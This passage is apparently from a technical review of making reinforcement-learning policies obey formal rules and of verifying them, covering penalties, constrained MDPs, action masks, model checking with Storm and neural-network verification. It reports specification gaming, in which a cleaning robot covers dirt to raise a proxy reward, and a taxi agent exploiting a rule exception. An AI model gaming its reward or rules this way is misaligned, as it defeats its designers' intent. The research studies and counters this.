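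With that table, we can calculate what we would have to guess elsewhere. From a1, the best possible return is 6 and the best lawful return is 2, so obeying the rule lowers the best return by exactly 4. If a trained policy breaks a rule, we can tell whether no lawful route existed, one existed but had a lower return, or the learner failed to find it. Bacchiani relies on this throughout, scoring learned policies against the exact optimum and computing satisfaction probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

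Lookup tables are practical only for small problems. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ states, too many for anyone to fill in a table. Bacchiani calls the small size of the environments a real limitation, especially for claims about deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) or continuous control, and adds that on larger problems the exact verdicts would become statistical. Lookup tables pose a more serious problem for the claim about internal computation, because they have almost none to examine. The designer decided that "alarm ringing" should be part of the state, and the table just has separate rows for it.

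Fixed layouts are a further problem. Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, and a policy that trains and runs on a single map can only show the first. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for example, a cleaning agent stopped concealing and abandoning dirt under constrained training, but on one fixed layout, and the paper makes no claim about layouts the agent hasn't seen. The agent also left two of the four units of dirt uncleaned, apparently because it was still moving back and forth near the edges of the grid. The paper attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, but an agent that gets less done also has fewer chances to break a rule.

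In a grid, the agent's concepts are also already defined. Each cell is either lava or not, and the label is always correct. A warehouse robot has to judge from a camera image whether something is an obstacle, and if it misjudges, it can break a rule it has otherwise learned well. Exact results carry over best to systems that are also small and discrete, such as the ones Bacchiani names: protocol controllers, task monitors, and the gates that decide whether a system may deploy.

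## How can training lead a policy to follow a rule?

Training on task reward alone leads a policy to follow a rule when doing so doesn't reduce its reward, or when the agent never discovers that breaking the rule would earn more. In the running grid, the hazard at b4 lies off every short route from the start, so an agent trained this way will avoid it even with no information about hazards. But the shortest route runs through the lava, so the same agent will cross the lava once it has found that route. Getting compliance in such cases requires changing the reward, changing how the agent chooses between actions, or removing some of its actions.

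### A penalty is a price

The obvious change is to subtract something whenever the agent breaks the rule. Take a map where reaching the goal earns 1, nothing else earns anything, and the discount factor is 0.95, so that arriving at step t is worth 0.95^(t−1). One route takes 6 steps and enters a hazard at step 3. The safe route takes 10 steps. With a penalty p for entering the hazard, the returns are:

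```
through the hazard:   0.95^5 − 0.95^2 × p  =  0.774 − 0.9025p
around the hazard:    0.95^9               =  0.630
```

Breaking the rule gives a higher return if the penalty p is below about 0.159. If a wall makes the safe route 20 steps long, that route's return drops to 0.95^19, or 0.377, and the threshold rises to about 0.439. With a penalty of 0.3, the agent therefore obeys the rule on the first map and breaks it on the second, even though training finds the best policy for the reward on both. The agent accepts the penalty whenever the detour would reduce its return by more. A thousand runs without a violation on the first map would give the designer no evidence about the second.

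Penalties also interact. In the running grid example, a penalty of 3 for breaking the lava rule lowers the return of the straight route from 6 to 3. The agent then prefers the six-move route past the alarm, which returns 4 but breaks a different rule.

In theory, a large enough penalty works. On the maps above, a penalty of 1 is always enough, because an agent that enters the hazard and then reaches the goal ends up below zero, and it could have had zero by standing still. More generally, the main result of *Safe Value Functions* (2021) is that any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers safe, as long as they start somewhere from which staying safe is possible.

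How large the penalty must be depends partly on how long a mistake takes to show. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models unsafe states as traps in which the agent loses p at every step forever, and compares a safe action with one that leads to a trap within H steps. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unsafe action can earn at most 1 per step for H steps before the losses start, while the safe action earns at least 0 per step. The safe action therefore always has the higher return if p > 1/γ^H − 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, p must exceed about 0.67 if the agent reaches the trap within 10 steps, and about 12 if it can take 50.

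Chance matters too. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study undiscounted tasks in which entering an unsafe state ends the episode. They prove that optimal policies are as safe as the environment allows once the penalty exceeds

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

Here D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any state. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. It is 1 when nothing is random and falls towards 0 as the agent loses control, which makes the required penalty grow without limit. Their smallest example has four states, with the goal two moves away, an unsafe state one move away, and a reward of −1 per move. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is also −1, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the episode after one move. The penalty for entering it has to exceed 2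 before the best policy is to go to the goal.

The theorem's converse, that any smaller penalty makes optimal policies unsafe, can't hold in general. No penalty is needed on a map whose shortest route already follows the rule, and even in the four-state example a smaller penalty sometimes worked. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is sufficient, not necessarily the smallest one that works.

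Too large a penalty can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 on a small lava grid where a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents trained with small penalties ended up in the lava, and those trained with large ones took longer to learn. To address this, they let the agent set its own penalty during training, based on the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. The agent settled on larger penalties when the grid was more random.

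### Penalising a cleaning robot

*Specification gaming* means earning the reward as written while missing what the designer wanted. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (October 2026), Hilda Osei built a 5 × 5 grid to provoke it. A robot has 40 steps to deal with four dirty cells. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot learns only from this proxy reward and some shaping that draws it towards dirt and the bin. The true reward, which the robot never receives, counts units delivered to the bin.

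After 500 episodes, the baseline robot reached a proxy reward of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true reward of 0. It had covered two cells and delivered nothing.

Osei then gave the robot one penalty point for each covering and one for still carrying dirt when the episode ended, and subtracted twice the total from the training reward. Osei describes the multiplier of 2 as Lagrangian, but it never changes, so this is a fixed penalty. After 800 episodes the penalised robot again reached a proxy of 23, but this time it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

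The most useful part of the paper is an accounting identity. Over an episode,

rise in proxy = true reward + cost

A unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost if the robot covers it, or picks it up and never delivers it. A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward, and an untouched unit adds nothing to any of the three. The cost therefore equals the proxy minus the true reward, so a designer can penalise that gap without measuring the true reward. As Osei acknowledges, this equality holds only if the robot carries one unit at a time.

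For the penalised robot, the reported figures are 3 = 2 + 1. That remaining cost of 1 is awkward. The robot covered nothing, so the cost can only come from a unit it was still carrying at the end. It delivered two units, abandoned one and never touched the fourth, although the text says that its policy was free of abandonment. (The baseline figures have a problem as well. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a final count of 23 means that three cells changed, but the accounting, 2 = 0 + 2, lists only two. The third was presumably in the robot's hands.)

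Discounting may explain the abandoned unit. Picking up dirt earns a reward of 1 at once, while the penalty of 2 arrives at the last step. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that lies 14 steps ahead is discounted to 0.98, so picking up a unit early and never delivering it returns slightly more than leaving it alone, though less than delivering it. The robot also can't tell when the last step is coming, because its input has no clock. Undertraining could have had the same effect.

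It is also hard to tell how much the penalty contributed. Half of every training batch for the penalised robot came from 20 demonstration episodes by an honest, hand-written policy. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in the memory buffer, and the robot's true reward fell back towards the baseline. That suggests the penalty wasn't enough by itself, but Osei reports no run with the demonstrations alone. Osei also used only one layout, so the robot may just have learned a route that obeys the rule in that room.

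### Limiting the cost instead of pricing it

A constrained MDP spares the designer from choosing a price. It gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and sets a limit L on the total. As Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, state the standard problem, the learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) < L

where J_r is the expected discounted reward and J_c the expected discounted cost. A common way to solve it is to train on reward − λ × cost and keep adjusting the multiplier λ:

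λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − L))

with η a small step size. While the policy costs too much, λ rises. On the map with the 20-step detour, a multiplier that starts at 0.3 would climb past 0.439, at which point the detour becomes worthwhile. The designer no longer needs to know how long the detour is.

The limit applies to an average, though. If entering the hazard costs 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy may enter it in roughly one run in twenty, or enter it often from a rare starting state and avoid it from all the others. Both would violate a rule that the policy must always avoid the hazard.

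The multiplier also can't help an agent that doesn't know how to obey the rule. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fill in Sudoku grids, where a violation means placing a number that already appears in the row or column. They compared PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with a version that adjusts a multiplier. On 2 × 2 grids, the multiplier cut the share of episodes with a violation from 14.9% to 0.7%. On 3 × 3 grids, the share was 99.6% with plain PPO and 99.9% with the multiplier. Both agents had negative rewards on the larger grids, so they hadn't learned to solve the puzzle, and a larger penalty for illegal moves doesn't show an agent which moves are legal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated robot navigation task, where agents trained with two constrained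 methods and a cost limit of 0 still collided often.

### Why ordering rules need memory

In the examples so far, the learner could always identify what it was being penalized for. Under the lava rule, it can do this only if its state records whether it has been to water.

Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 10 for breaking the lava rule, and the agent sees only which cell it is in. Going from b1 through the lava to the goal takes three moves and returns 7, or −3 with the penalty. The Q-table has one entry for "right at b1", and training pulls it towards 7 when the agent has been to water and towards −3 when it hasn't. If the agent had been to water on half of those visits, the entry hovers around 2. Leaving the alarm route aside, the best way round the lava returns 3, so the agent takes the detour even when it has been to water. If it had been to water on three visits out of four, the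 entry hovers around 4.5, and the agent crosses the lava whether it has been to water or not. A larger penalty would keep it off the lava altogether, which satisfies the rule here but would make the agent fail any task that requires crossing after the water.

The agent has to observe or remember how far the rule has progressed, so the running grid's state includes water and the alarm. More generally, Bacchiani pairs the state with a residual formula, the part of the specification that the rest of the run must still satisfy. When the agent steps on c2, the residual formula gains "eventually reset", which disappears when the agent reaches e3. Manganaris and colleagues give their agents the state of an automaton built from the formula and the subgoals that matter at that stage.

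Either way, the designer supplies the memory of the rule's progress. A network that takes the whole run so far as input could instead learn to track that progress itself.

### Rewarding the formula

Once the state tracks the specification, the reward can come directly from the specification. Bacchiani's sparse acceptance reward gives a fixed amount at the end of a run if the trace satisfies the formula, and nothing otherwise. Maximising expected return then maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. There is no penalty for violations to set incorrectly, and if any policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every optimal policy does.

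The agent also learns no preference about anything the formula leaves out. On the grid in the running example, a lawful route of eight moves earns the same reward as one of twelve. A more practical problem is that an untrained agent learns nothing until it completes a lawful run by chance.

Shaping by progress addresses this by rewarding steps towards satisfaction, but it has to be done carefully. On the running grid, suppose the agent got a bonus of 5 for resetting the alarm. The eight-move route that sets off the alarm and then resets it would return 2 + 5 = 7, more than any other route, so the agent would set off the alarm on purpose to collect the bonus. Potential-based shaping avoids this by assigning each situation a number Φ, which is higher when the run is closer to satisfying the formula, and adding the change in Φ to the reward at each step. If Φ falls by 5 when the alarm goes off,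 the agent loses 5 then and regains it at the reset, so the two changes cancel out.

Bacchiani proves that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are best. Over a run of H steps, the shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + … + [Φ(H) − Φ(H−1)] = Φ(H) − Φ(0)

since everything in between cancels. The policy has no influence over Φ(0), and Φ(H) takes one value if the run satisfied the formula and a lower one if it didn't. The expected shaped return is therefore c + k × satisfaction probability, with k positive, and the same policies maximise it. The proof doesn't cover bonuses of other kinds, such as the one for resetting the alarm. Nor does it mean that learners end up in the same place, and the choice of reward can still affect which rules they break and whether a rule ever gets exercised.

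It is also possible to leave the reward alone and put the formula into the training loss. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard and colleagues do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. Their main example is the Trajectory Transformer, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts the next word. The training loss is

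loss = α × logic loss + (1 − α) × prediction loss

The logic loss is the negative log of the estimated probability that runs generated by the network satisfy the formula. The method estimates this probability by sampling whole runs and feeding them through a softened version of the formula's automaton, which works with probabilities so that gradients can pass through it. The method needs whole runs because no single step shows whether the agent will both avoid every bomb and eventually reach a goal.

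They tested it on ColourBomb, a grid with walls, bombs and coloured goal cells. These are the Trajectory Transformer's results without the logic loss and with the best weight for each rule:

| Rule | α | Satisfied the rule | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hit a bomb | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| Never hit a bomb | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% |
| Reach a goal and never hit a bomb | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
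| Reach a goal and never hit a bomb | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% |

The improvement on the plain safety rule is real, but the agent still hits a bomb in almost half its runs. Satisfaction of the combined rule more than doubled from a tiny base, but the gain came entirely from reaching a goal slightly more often, not from avoiding bombs.

A Decision Transformer, a related network that chooses actions to match a requested return, did far better. Without the logic loss it hit a bomb in every run, and giving the loss a weight of up to 0.4 did not change this. At 0.6 it avoided all the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached a goal in every run. Ansarifard and colleagues do not explain why the two networks differed. One possible explanation is that the logic loss is computed on runs that the network generates, and a Trajectory Transformer generates the states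 as well as the actions. It could therefore lower the loss by predicting fewer bombs without getting better at avoiding them.

### Counting violations separately

An agent can estimate reward and violations separately instead of combining them into one number. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of a self-driving taxi in a city. A customer is waiting at the roadside with a parking spot nearby, the speed limit is 50 km/h, and stopping on the road is against the rules.

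| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop here | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, which leaves 30 and 50 km/h, and then takes the one with the highest reward. A single combined score would need a penalty above 40 to keep the taxi from stopping on the road, and above 140 if the reward for stopping there rose to 200. Because the agent compares violations first, no reward can make it choose an action with more expected violations. Alcaraz's main argument against penalties is that if rewards have no upper bound, neither does the penalty needed.

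The weakness is that tiny estimation errors can determine which action the agent chooses. If training leaves one action with an estimate of 0.001 expected violations and another with 0.002, the agent discards the second no matter how good it is otherwise. Alcaraz therefore also tries a version with a tolerance, which keeps every action within a set margin of the lowest estimate. This again lets the agent trade violations for reward, up to the margin. On a grid where a small strip of pavement offered a shortcut, an agent with a tolerance of one violation took it.

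On a 10 × 10 taxi grid with rules against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road, the strict version learned to commit no violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. It lost the other 2 points by wasting a move. One of the rules depends on the time of day, but the agent observes the time only in blocks of five steps, so it couldn't detect that morning was about to end.

In another version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and the speeding rule exempted a taxi that was running late with a passenger in the evening. The agent learned to idle until evening, pick up its passenger and then drive fast. It committed no violations and earned the maximum reward. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent that gives priority to avoiding violations follows the rule as written, including its exceptions, and will arrange to qualify for an exception if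 that earns more reward.

Manganaris and colleagues also separate the two estimates, but their safety value estimates the worst safety reading at any later point in the run rather than a count. It is positive if the agent stays safe throughout and negative if it doesn't. The agent takes the most rewarding action among those with a positive safety value. Learning whether the agent will ever become unsafe is much easier than learning the total amount of violation over time. When they replaced the worst reading with a standard sum of costs and kept the rest of the method, success on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

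They also compared their method with two common alternatives on a task where a simulated quadcopter has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. Their agent succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 15% for a method that gives a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step and 2.5% for one that ends the run at the first violation. The separate safety value is not the only reason for this success. The method also learns from failed attempts by treating whatever the agent reached as the goal, and without this, its success rate across nearly all the tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

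### Blocking the action

A shield or action mask removes actions that break the rule, so the policy doesn't need to prefer lawful ones. If a policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three actions and the mask blocks the first, the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they add up to 1.

Han and colleagues use a mask of this kind in their Sudoku experiments. The agent gets the rules in logical form, and a separate network learns to recognise which facts hold on the board, so that the mask can determine which moves are legal. On 5 × 5 grids, PPO broke a rule in 100% of episodes, with or without an adjusted multiplier. With the mask, the figure was 4.3%. The remaining violations occur because the network makes mistakes in recognising those facts, especially early in training.

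This compliance is impressive, but we can infer little about the policy from it. A blocked move has probability zero after rescaling, whatever score the policy gives it, so training does not directly lower that score. The policy may keep scoring an illegal move highly, with only the mask preventing it from making the move. The effect is even clearer in a Q-table, where the entry for an action the agent can never try keeps its starting value.

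In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a mask is applied to a policy trained without one. They used a simulated warehouse robot that fetches and delivers items while a forklift drives around. A behaviour tree, a hand-built structure that checks conditions such as "have item", selects which of several learned controllers runs the robot. The progress constraints forbid a controller from undoing a step the robot has already completed, for example by dropping the item on the way.

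The mask has to look ahead. In a simpler test, the researchers put a slope next to an unsafe area. Nothing bad happens at the moment the agent steps onto the slope, but its actions stop having any effect and it slides into the unsafe area. A mask that blocked only immediate violations would let it step on. Rietz and colleagues instead learn a feasibility value,

V(x) = min[ l(x), max V(x′) ]

where l(x) is positive if state x itself satisfies the constraint, and the maximum runs over the states x′ that the agent can reach next. V is the worst moment still to come if the agent does its best to stay out of trouble, which makes it a close relative of the safety value in Manganaris and colleagues' method. On the slope it is already negative, so the mask blocks the step.

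In the warehouse, they trained controllers with no constraints, with a penalty for breaking them, and with the mask in place throughout. They also took the first two kinds and switched the mask on only after training. Each row covers 1,000 episodes:

| Training | Mask during the test | Success | Ran out of time | Episodes with a dropped item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | No | 78% | 3% | 54.6% |
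| No constraints | Yes | 44% | 31% | 0.2% |
| Penalty | No | 83% | 1% | 13.8% |
| Penalty | Yes | 82% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Mask | Yes | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Switching the mask on late almost eliminated dropped items, but the success rate fell from 78% to 44%. Rietz and colleagues suggest that the controllers had come to depend on moves that the mask forbids. For example, the placing controller might have learned to release items from too high up. With that move blocked, it would have no alternative and would stall until time ran out.

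The penalty rows are more relevant to what a policy has learned. Adding the mask to those controllers barely changed their success rate, so they can't have been relying much on forbidden moves. This is modest evidence that the penalty taught the controllers at least part of the rule, although without the mask they still dropped an item in about one episode in seven.

Training with the mask gave the best results, but the robot still violated the rule about keeping a safe distance from the forklift in 19.3% of episodes, down from 37.7% with no constraints. The forklift moves by itself, and the mask's accuracy depends on how well the robot estimates where the forklift will go. The robot never dropped an item, but the controllers and the mask produced that result together. Rietz and colleagues don't report a test with the mask switched off after training, which would show whether the controllers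 had learned to hold on to the item or the mask had only blocked them from releasing it.

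## How can a policy be tested against a specification?

A simple test of the warehouse controllers would be to turn the mask off and count dropped items. Testers can do much the same with any policy and any rule. They turn the rule into a monitor, choose starting states, let the policy act, and record the violations. It is harder to decide what to count and how strongly a count of zero suggests that the policy follows the rule.

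### Counting violations

On the running grid, the monitor for the lava rule starts as "pending". It switches to "satisfied" if the agent reaches water and to "broken" if the agent reaches lava first, and doesn't change after that. If the run ends while the monitor is still pending, the rule holds. The alarm monitor starts at "nothing owed", switches to "reset owed" when the alarm goes off, and switches back when the agent reaches the reset cell. It gives a verdict only when the run ends, and reports a violation if a reset is still owed.

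The starting states determine whether the runs test observed compliance from a1, compliance from all sixteen ordinary starts, or compliance under pressure, with the alarm already ringing.

A tester needs to count both the violations of each rule and the opportunities to break it. An opportunity to break the alarm rule is a run in which the alarm goes off. If a tester records only "300 runs, no violations", nobody can tell later how many of those runs could have broken each rule.

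This matters a lot for the statistics. If a policy breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean runs, the bound is 0.99%. But if the alarm went off in only 15 of them, the bound on the chance that the policy ignores a ringing alarm uses n = 15 and is 18.1%. A policy that ignores one alarm in six would get through 15 alarms without a violation about 6.5% of the time.

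Getting the second bound down to 1% takes 299 runs with an alarm, or about 6,000 runs in all if alarms stay as rare as they were. It is much cheaper to start runs with the alarm already ringing. The result then describes the states the tester picked, which may differ from the ones the policy gets itself into. (Whether the rule made any difference in the other 285 runs is a separate matter.)

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so it doesn't apply to repeated runs from a1 on the running grid, which are all identical. For it to apply, something must vary between runs, such as the starting state, the policy's choices or the effects of its actions.

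When violations occur, a tester can estimate their rate from samples too. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes this as statistical model checking. In one version, a neural network picks the actions in a formal model of a simple driving game, and the tester checks each simulated run against the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to put the estimate within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% confidence, however many states the task has. That makes sampling attractive for large problems, but it is a poor way to find rare violations, since a policy that fails once in a million runs will usually show no failures in a sample of that size.

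### Computing the probability instead

For small problems, a tester who has a full model of the task can skip the sampling. Fixing the policy determines how the agent chooses actions, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where each state leads to the next with known probabilities. The tester finds the probability of moving from one state to another by multiplying the policy's probability for each action by the chance that the action leads there, then adding up the results.

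Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, illustrate this with four states, A to D. From A, the action UP leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. DOWN leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The policy chooses UP 30% of the time and DOWN 70% of the time, so the chain moves from A as follows:

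```
to B:   0.3 × 0.2               =  0.06
to C:   0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4   =  0.52
to D:   0.7 × 0.6               =  0.42
```

To turn this into a violation probability, suppose that B is the goal, D is a hazard, and C leads back to A. Let x be the chance that an agent at A ever enters the hazard. It enters the hazard on this move with probability 0.42, and with probability 0.52 it returns to A, where its chance is again x. So x = 0.42 + 0.52x, which gives x = 0.875. A bigger chain has one such equation for every state, and a program called a probabilistic model checker solves them together.

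Gross and Spieker check policies with Storm, a widely used model checker. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), Storm analyzes the whole chain and is accurate up to a small numerical error. It can also analyze the MDP without a policy to find the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. In the example, an agent that always chooses UP never enters the hazard and one that always chooses DOWN is certain to, so the range is 0 to 1 and the policy's entire 0.875 probability of entering the hazard is avoidable. If the lowest possible probability were 0.8, the same policy would look much better, because only 0.075 would be avoidable.

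When rules depend on past events, the model's states must also record how far each rule has progressed, as in the 80-state version of the running grid example. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that combining the model with a rule's automaton can make the model exponentially larger.

To keep the chain small, Gross and Spieker build it outwards from the starting state. They query the policy at each state they reach and follow only the actions to which it gives a probability above zero. The size of the network doesn't matter, since the method only looks at its outputs. An earlier version followed just the most likely action in each state. They compared the two on three small games:

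| Property | Most likely action only | All actions with probability above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The policy looks perfectly safe under the shortcut, but the full calculation gives a collision probability of 1.0. I'd be careful with that 1.0, because the property has no time limit. If the policy has even a one in a thousand chance of colliding at each step and the game goes on indefinitely, it will eventually collide. A policy that rarely collides would therefore score 1.0, the same as one that collides constantly. Measuring the probability of a collision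 within a fixed number of steps, such as the 100 used in Avoidance, would distinguish the two.

Freeway allows a rough comparison between sampling and the exact figure. The agent earns 1 for each safe crossing. Its average reward over a window of 100 training episodes was 0.78, while the exact figure for the trained policy is 0.7. Chance alone could explain a gap of that size in 100 episodes.

Gross and Spieker acknowledge that the method requires discrete states and actions and a policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. It works for almost any kind of policy that meets these conditions, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to language models.

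The answer is also exact only for the model, so it is wrong if the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one. Storm offers some help because it can also check interval MDPs, in which the modeller gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this.

### Checking the network itself

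When a robot reads distances from sensors, its policy can't practically be checked one state at a time. Neural-network verification instead treats the policy as a mathematical function. The tester specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier determines whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. In Marzari and colleagues' example, the inputs are all the sensor readings that could come from an obstacle straight ahead, allowing for some noise, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "forward" gets the highest score.

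One way to test a policy against a specification is to give a solver the policy network and a property the specification requires. The solver either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The other way is to compute bounds on the network's outputs, layer by layer, for the whole range of inputs. The resulting set contains every output the network can produce for those inputs, and usually some that it can't. If the set contains no forbidden outputs, the policy is safe for every input in the range. If it contains only forbidden outputs, every input in the range causes a violation. If only part of the set is forbidden, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in that part.

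For example, suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1. It scores "forward" as x and "turn" as x + 0.2, so it always turns. But a verifier that bounds each score separately gets 0 to 1 for "forward" and 0.2 to 1.2 for "turn". Those bounds allow "forward" to score 1 while "turn" scores 0.2, which can't happen because both scores depend on the same x. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces solves the problem. For x between 0 and 0.1, "forward" scores at most 0.1 and "turn" at least 0.2, and the same gap separates the bounds in the other nine pieces. With nine inputs, though, splitting each range into ten makes a billion pieces, so practical verifiers use tighter bounds and choose carefully where to split.

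*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) used a solver to test 780 policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Each network has nine inputs (seven distance sensors, plus the direction and distance of the target) and two layers of 16 neurons, and it chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% in training. For 752 of them, the solver found sensor readings at which the robot drives into an obstacle even though it could turn away.

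Each of the 752 policies that make up the 96% has at least one reading that makes it crash, but that reading could be so rare that the policy seldom crashes. The solver could combine readings in any way within the limits, because a robot without a map could meet any arrangement of obstacles. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that policies the solver had flagged were flawed, so the failures aren't just artefacts of the method. These policies had high success rates but did badly in verification, which measures something different.

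Some newer methods also measure the size of the violating region, but exact measurement can be slow. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the region, while a probabilistic method found 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

Each of these checks covers a single decision. That is enough for part of the hazard rule, such as "never go right at a4", but it is less useful for the alarm rule. A tester could check that the agent never steps onto the goal while the alarm is ringing. However, an agent that wanders until its twelve moves run out also breaks the rule, and detecting that requires following the whole run.

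To check several steps, the verifier has to link copies of the network so that the action from one copy affects the input to the next. Amir and colleagues did this for loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. They spaced the sensors 30° apart and made each turn 30°, so after a turn six of the seven readings are the old ones shifted by one place. A left-right-left-right loop takes two copies of the network, and the solver usually finished within minutes. A full circle takes twelve copies and usually ran for hours. Almost 10% of all queries, all of them for full circles, hit the twelve-hour limit, which does not count as a pass. Only two of the 780 policies passed all six properties, three for loops and three for collisions.

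Methods based on bounds also work poorly on long runs. The set of possible states after one step becomes the input to the next, so the bounds get looser as the run continues.

A verification result also applies only to the exact weights the verifier checked. Amir and colleagues saved each policy at five points in training and found that some passed a full-circle check at one point and failed it later. This happened in 21 cases with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and in one with PPO.

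### Searching for failures

When it isn't feasible to prove that a policy meets its specification, a tester can still search for failures. In search-based testing, a program uses the results of earlier tests to choose new ones that are more likely to expose a failure. Some versions imitate evolution by scoring each test on how badly the policy did, then combining and altering the highest-scoring tests to make the next batch.

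*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) focuses on boundary states, where at least one next step makes an unsafe outcome unavoidable. In the previous section's example, the last firm ground before the slope beside the unsafe area is a boundary state. The method follows a reference run to a point at or near such a state, lets the policy control the agent for a fixed number of steps, and fails the policy if the agent reaches an unsafe state in that time.

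Fuzz testing makes random changes to a starting point and checks whether they cause failures. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, fuzz neural policies for planning puzzles by taking random walks of up to five steps from states they have already collected. They can bias the walks towards states from which the policy needs more steps to reach the goal. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, this bias raised the share of test states that exposed an avoidable failure from 8.5% to 64.4%. Because the search was designed to find failures, 64.4% is not an estimate of how often the policy fails in normal use, and results from such a search do not belong in the formula for clean runs.

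Amir and colleagues compared their solver with a search that follows the network's gradients towards a violation. The solver found collisions in 2,126 queries and the gradient search in 1,421, so the search missed a third of the violations. It also cannot prove that a policy is safe.

When the tester doesn't know what the right behaviour is, metamorphic testing can still find faults by comparing two runs. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent landing a spaceship, which should use more thrust if gravity doubles, whatever the right amount is. For a policy that sees the map of a grid, a tester could turn the hazard at b4 into ordinary floor. Every lawful route is still lawful, so a policy that reached the goal lawfully before is faulty if it doesn't do so again. Success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a policy that crosses the lava on both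 maps also behaves consistently. Gross and colleagues describe these relations as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Testers can also change the map or the physics to find where a policy stops working.

### Bad decisions and impossible tasks

Suppose a test starts the agent on c2 with the alarm ringing and two moves left. The reset cell is three moves away, so every policy breaks the alarm rule from there. This failure shouldn't count against the policy, and retraining wouldn't prevent it.

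Steinmetz and colleagues therefore define a bug as a state from which the policy does worse than some other policy would. Let V^π(s) be 1 if the policy π avoids failure from state s, and 0 if it fails. Let V*(s) be the best value that any policy can get from s. Then s is a bug if V^π(s) = 0 and V*(s) = 1. Running the policy from s gives V^π(s), but finding V*(s) requires a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that avoids failure.

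A raw failure count does not separate bugs from failures the policy could not have avoided. In MatchingBlocksworld, a variant in which a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable, Steinmetz and colleagues found that only 1.1% of the policy's failures were bugs, on average. In the other 98.9%, no solution existed from the test state. In the standard Blocksworld, where the agent can undo any move, all the failures were bugs.

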